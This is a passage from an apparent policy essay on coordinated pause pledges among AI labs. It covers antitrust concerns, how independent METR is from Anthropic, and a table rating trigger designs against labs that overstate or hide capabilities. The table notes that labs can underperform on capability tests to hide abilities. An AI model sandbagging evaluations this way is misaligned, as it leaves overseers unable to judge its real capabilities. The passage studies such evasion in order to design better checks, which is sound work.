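Competitors that agree to stop developing products can look like a cartel, and Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as a particular obstacle to coordinated pausing. They think having a third party pass on the notifications could avoid some of these concerns. Rivals would then not exchange sensitive information directly, but they would still have agreed to hold back together. A legal duty to pause addresses the problem better, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of making a deal. Labs could also adopt the same limits separately, as Pachocki proposed, though a regulator might still ask whether they had coordinated. Until the law is clear, a lab that doesn't want to pause can plausibly cite antitrust law, and outsiders won't know whether that is its real reason.

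The evidence that would convince a lab's rivals can also reveal its trade secrets. An evaluator could announce only whether the lab had met the trigger, which would reveal little about the lab's methods. The rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop good safety standards from opaque judgments. A second evaluator could re-examine a random selection of cases under the same confidentiality rules, and both evaluators could publish their methods. This would make careless or biased verdicts easier to detect, although rivals would still have to accept conclusions drawn from evidence they couldn't see.

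Doubts about the evaluator's independence are harder to answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the rules for accountants.

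METR's record partly answers the concern that an evaluator will only try to please the company hosting it. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's October review was blunt about misalignment, and in November METR disagreed with Anthropic over the threshold for research speed-up.

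These findings embarrassed Anthropic, but none forced it to stop a training run. Evaluators' friendship with a company and dependence on it would matter more when their verdict could make the company lose its lead. That is when the company gains most from a false report and the pledge most needs reliable checks. Several labs could pay evaluators jointly through a common fund, under fixed contracts that no single company could end early. Rivals could also choose some of the inspectors, subject to confidentiality. Gyges's comparison with bank supervision suggests that government supervisors would be a stronger remedy, because a bank can't dismiss a supervisor who annoys it.

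### The designs compared

The ratings below assume that a lab's claims matter to its rivals and that the lab will bluff if bluffing benefits it. They are judgments about incentives, since no developer has yet tested most of these pledge terms under pressure.

| Design | Against overstating | Against concealing | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on claims or forecasts | Weak | Weak | Honest leaders |
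| Trigger based on test scores | Good | Weak, because labs can underperform | Fresh tests and outside training to bring out hidden abilities |
| Trigger based on computing power | Weak, because distant labs can buy chips | Moderate, and weaker as algorithms improve | Chip inspections and limits that tighten |
| Trigger based on conduct | Good, because boasts don't affect it | Moderate | Complete logs and a broad definition of capabilities work |
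| Trigger that also binds the lab that sets it off | Good | Harmful, because candour costs most near AGI | Rivals that pause at the same time, and frequent audits |
| Help only after inspection | Good | None | Strict inspectors, and help given in stages |
| Response in proportion to the evidence | Moderate; it removes the gain from easy tests | Moderate, for the same reason | Auditors who can measure partial cutbacks |
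| Expiry and retesting | Good | Moderate | Varied tests on surprise dates, with every result reported |
| Forfeited deposits | Good | Weak if a lab pays only after reaching AGI | An independent holder and a checkable breach |
| Disclosure only if the other side discloses | Moderate | Moderate among labs that take part | Comparable data that somebody has checked |
| Start once enough developers join | Good, if closeness to AGI plays no part | Weak, because a lab can sign and cheat | The leading labs as members, and inspections |
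| One outside auditor for all labs, with penalties | Good | Moderate; better for conduct than for closeness to AGI | Employee-like access, secure funding and penalties that grow with the prize |
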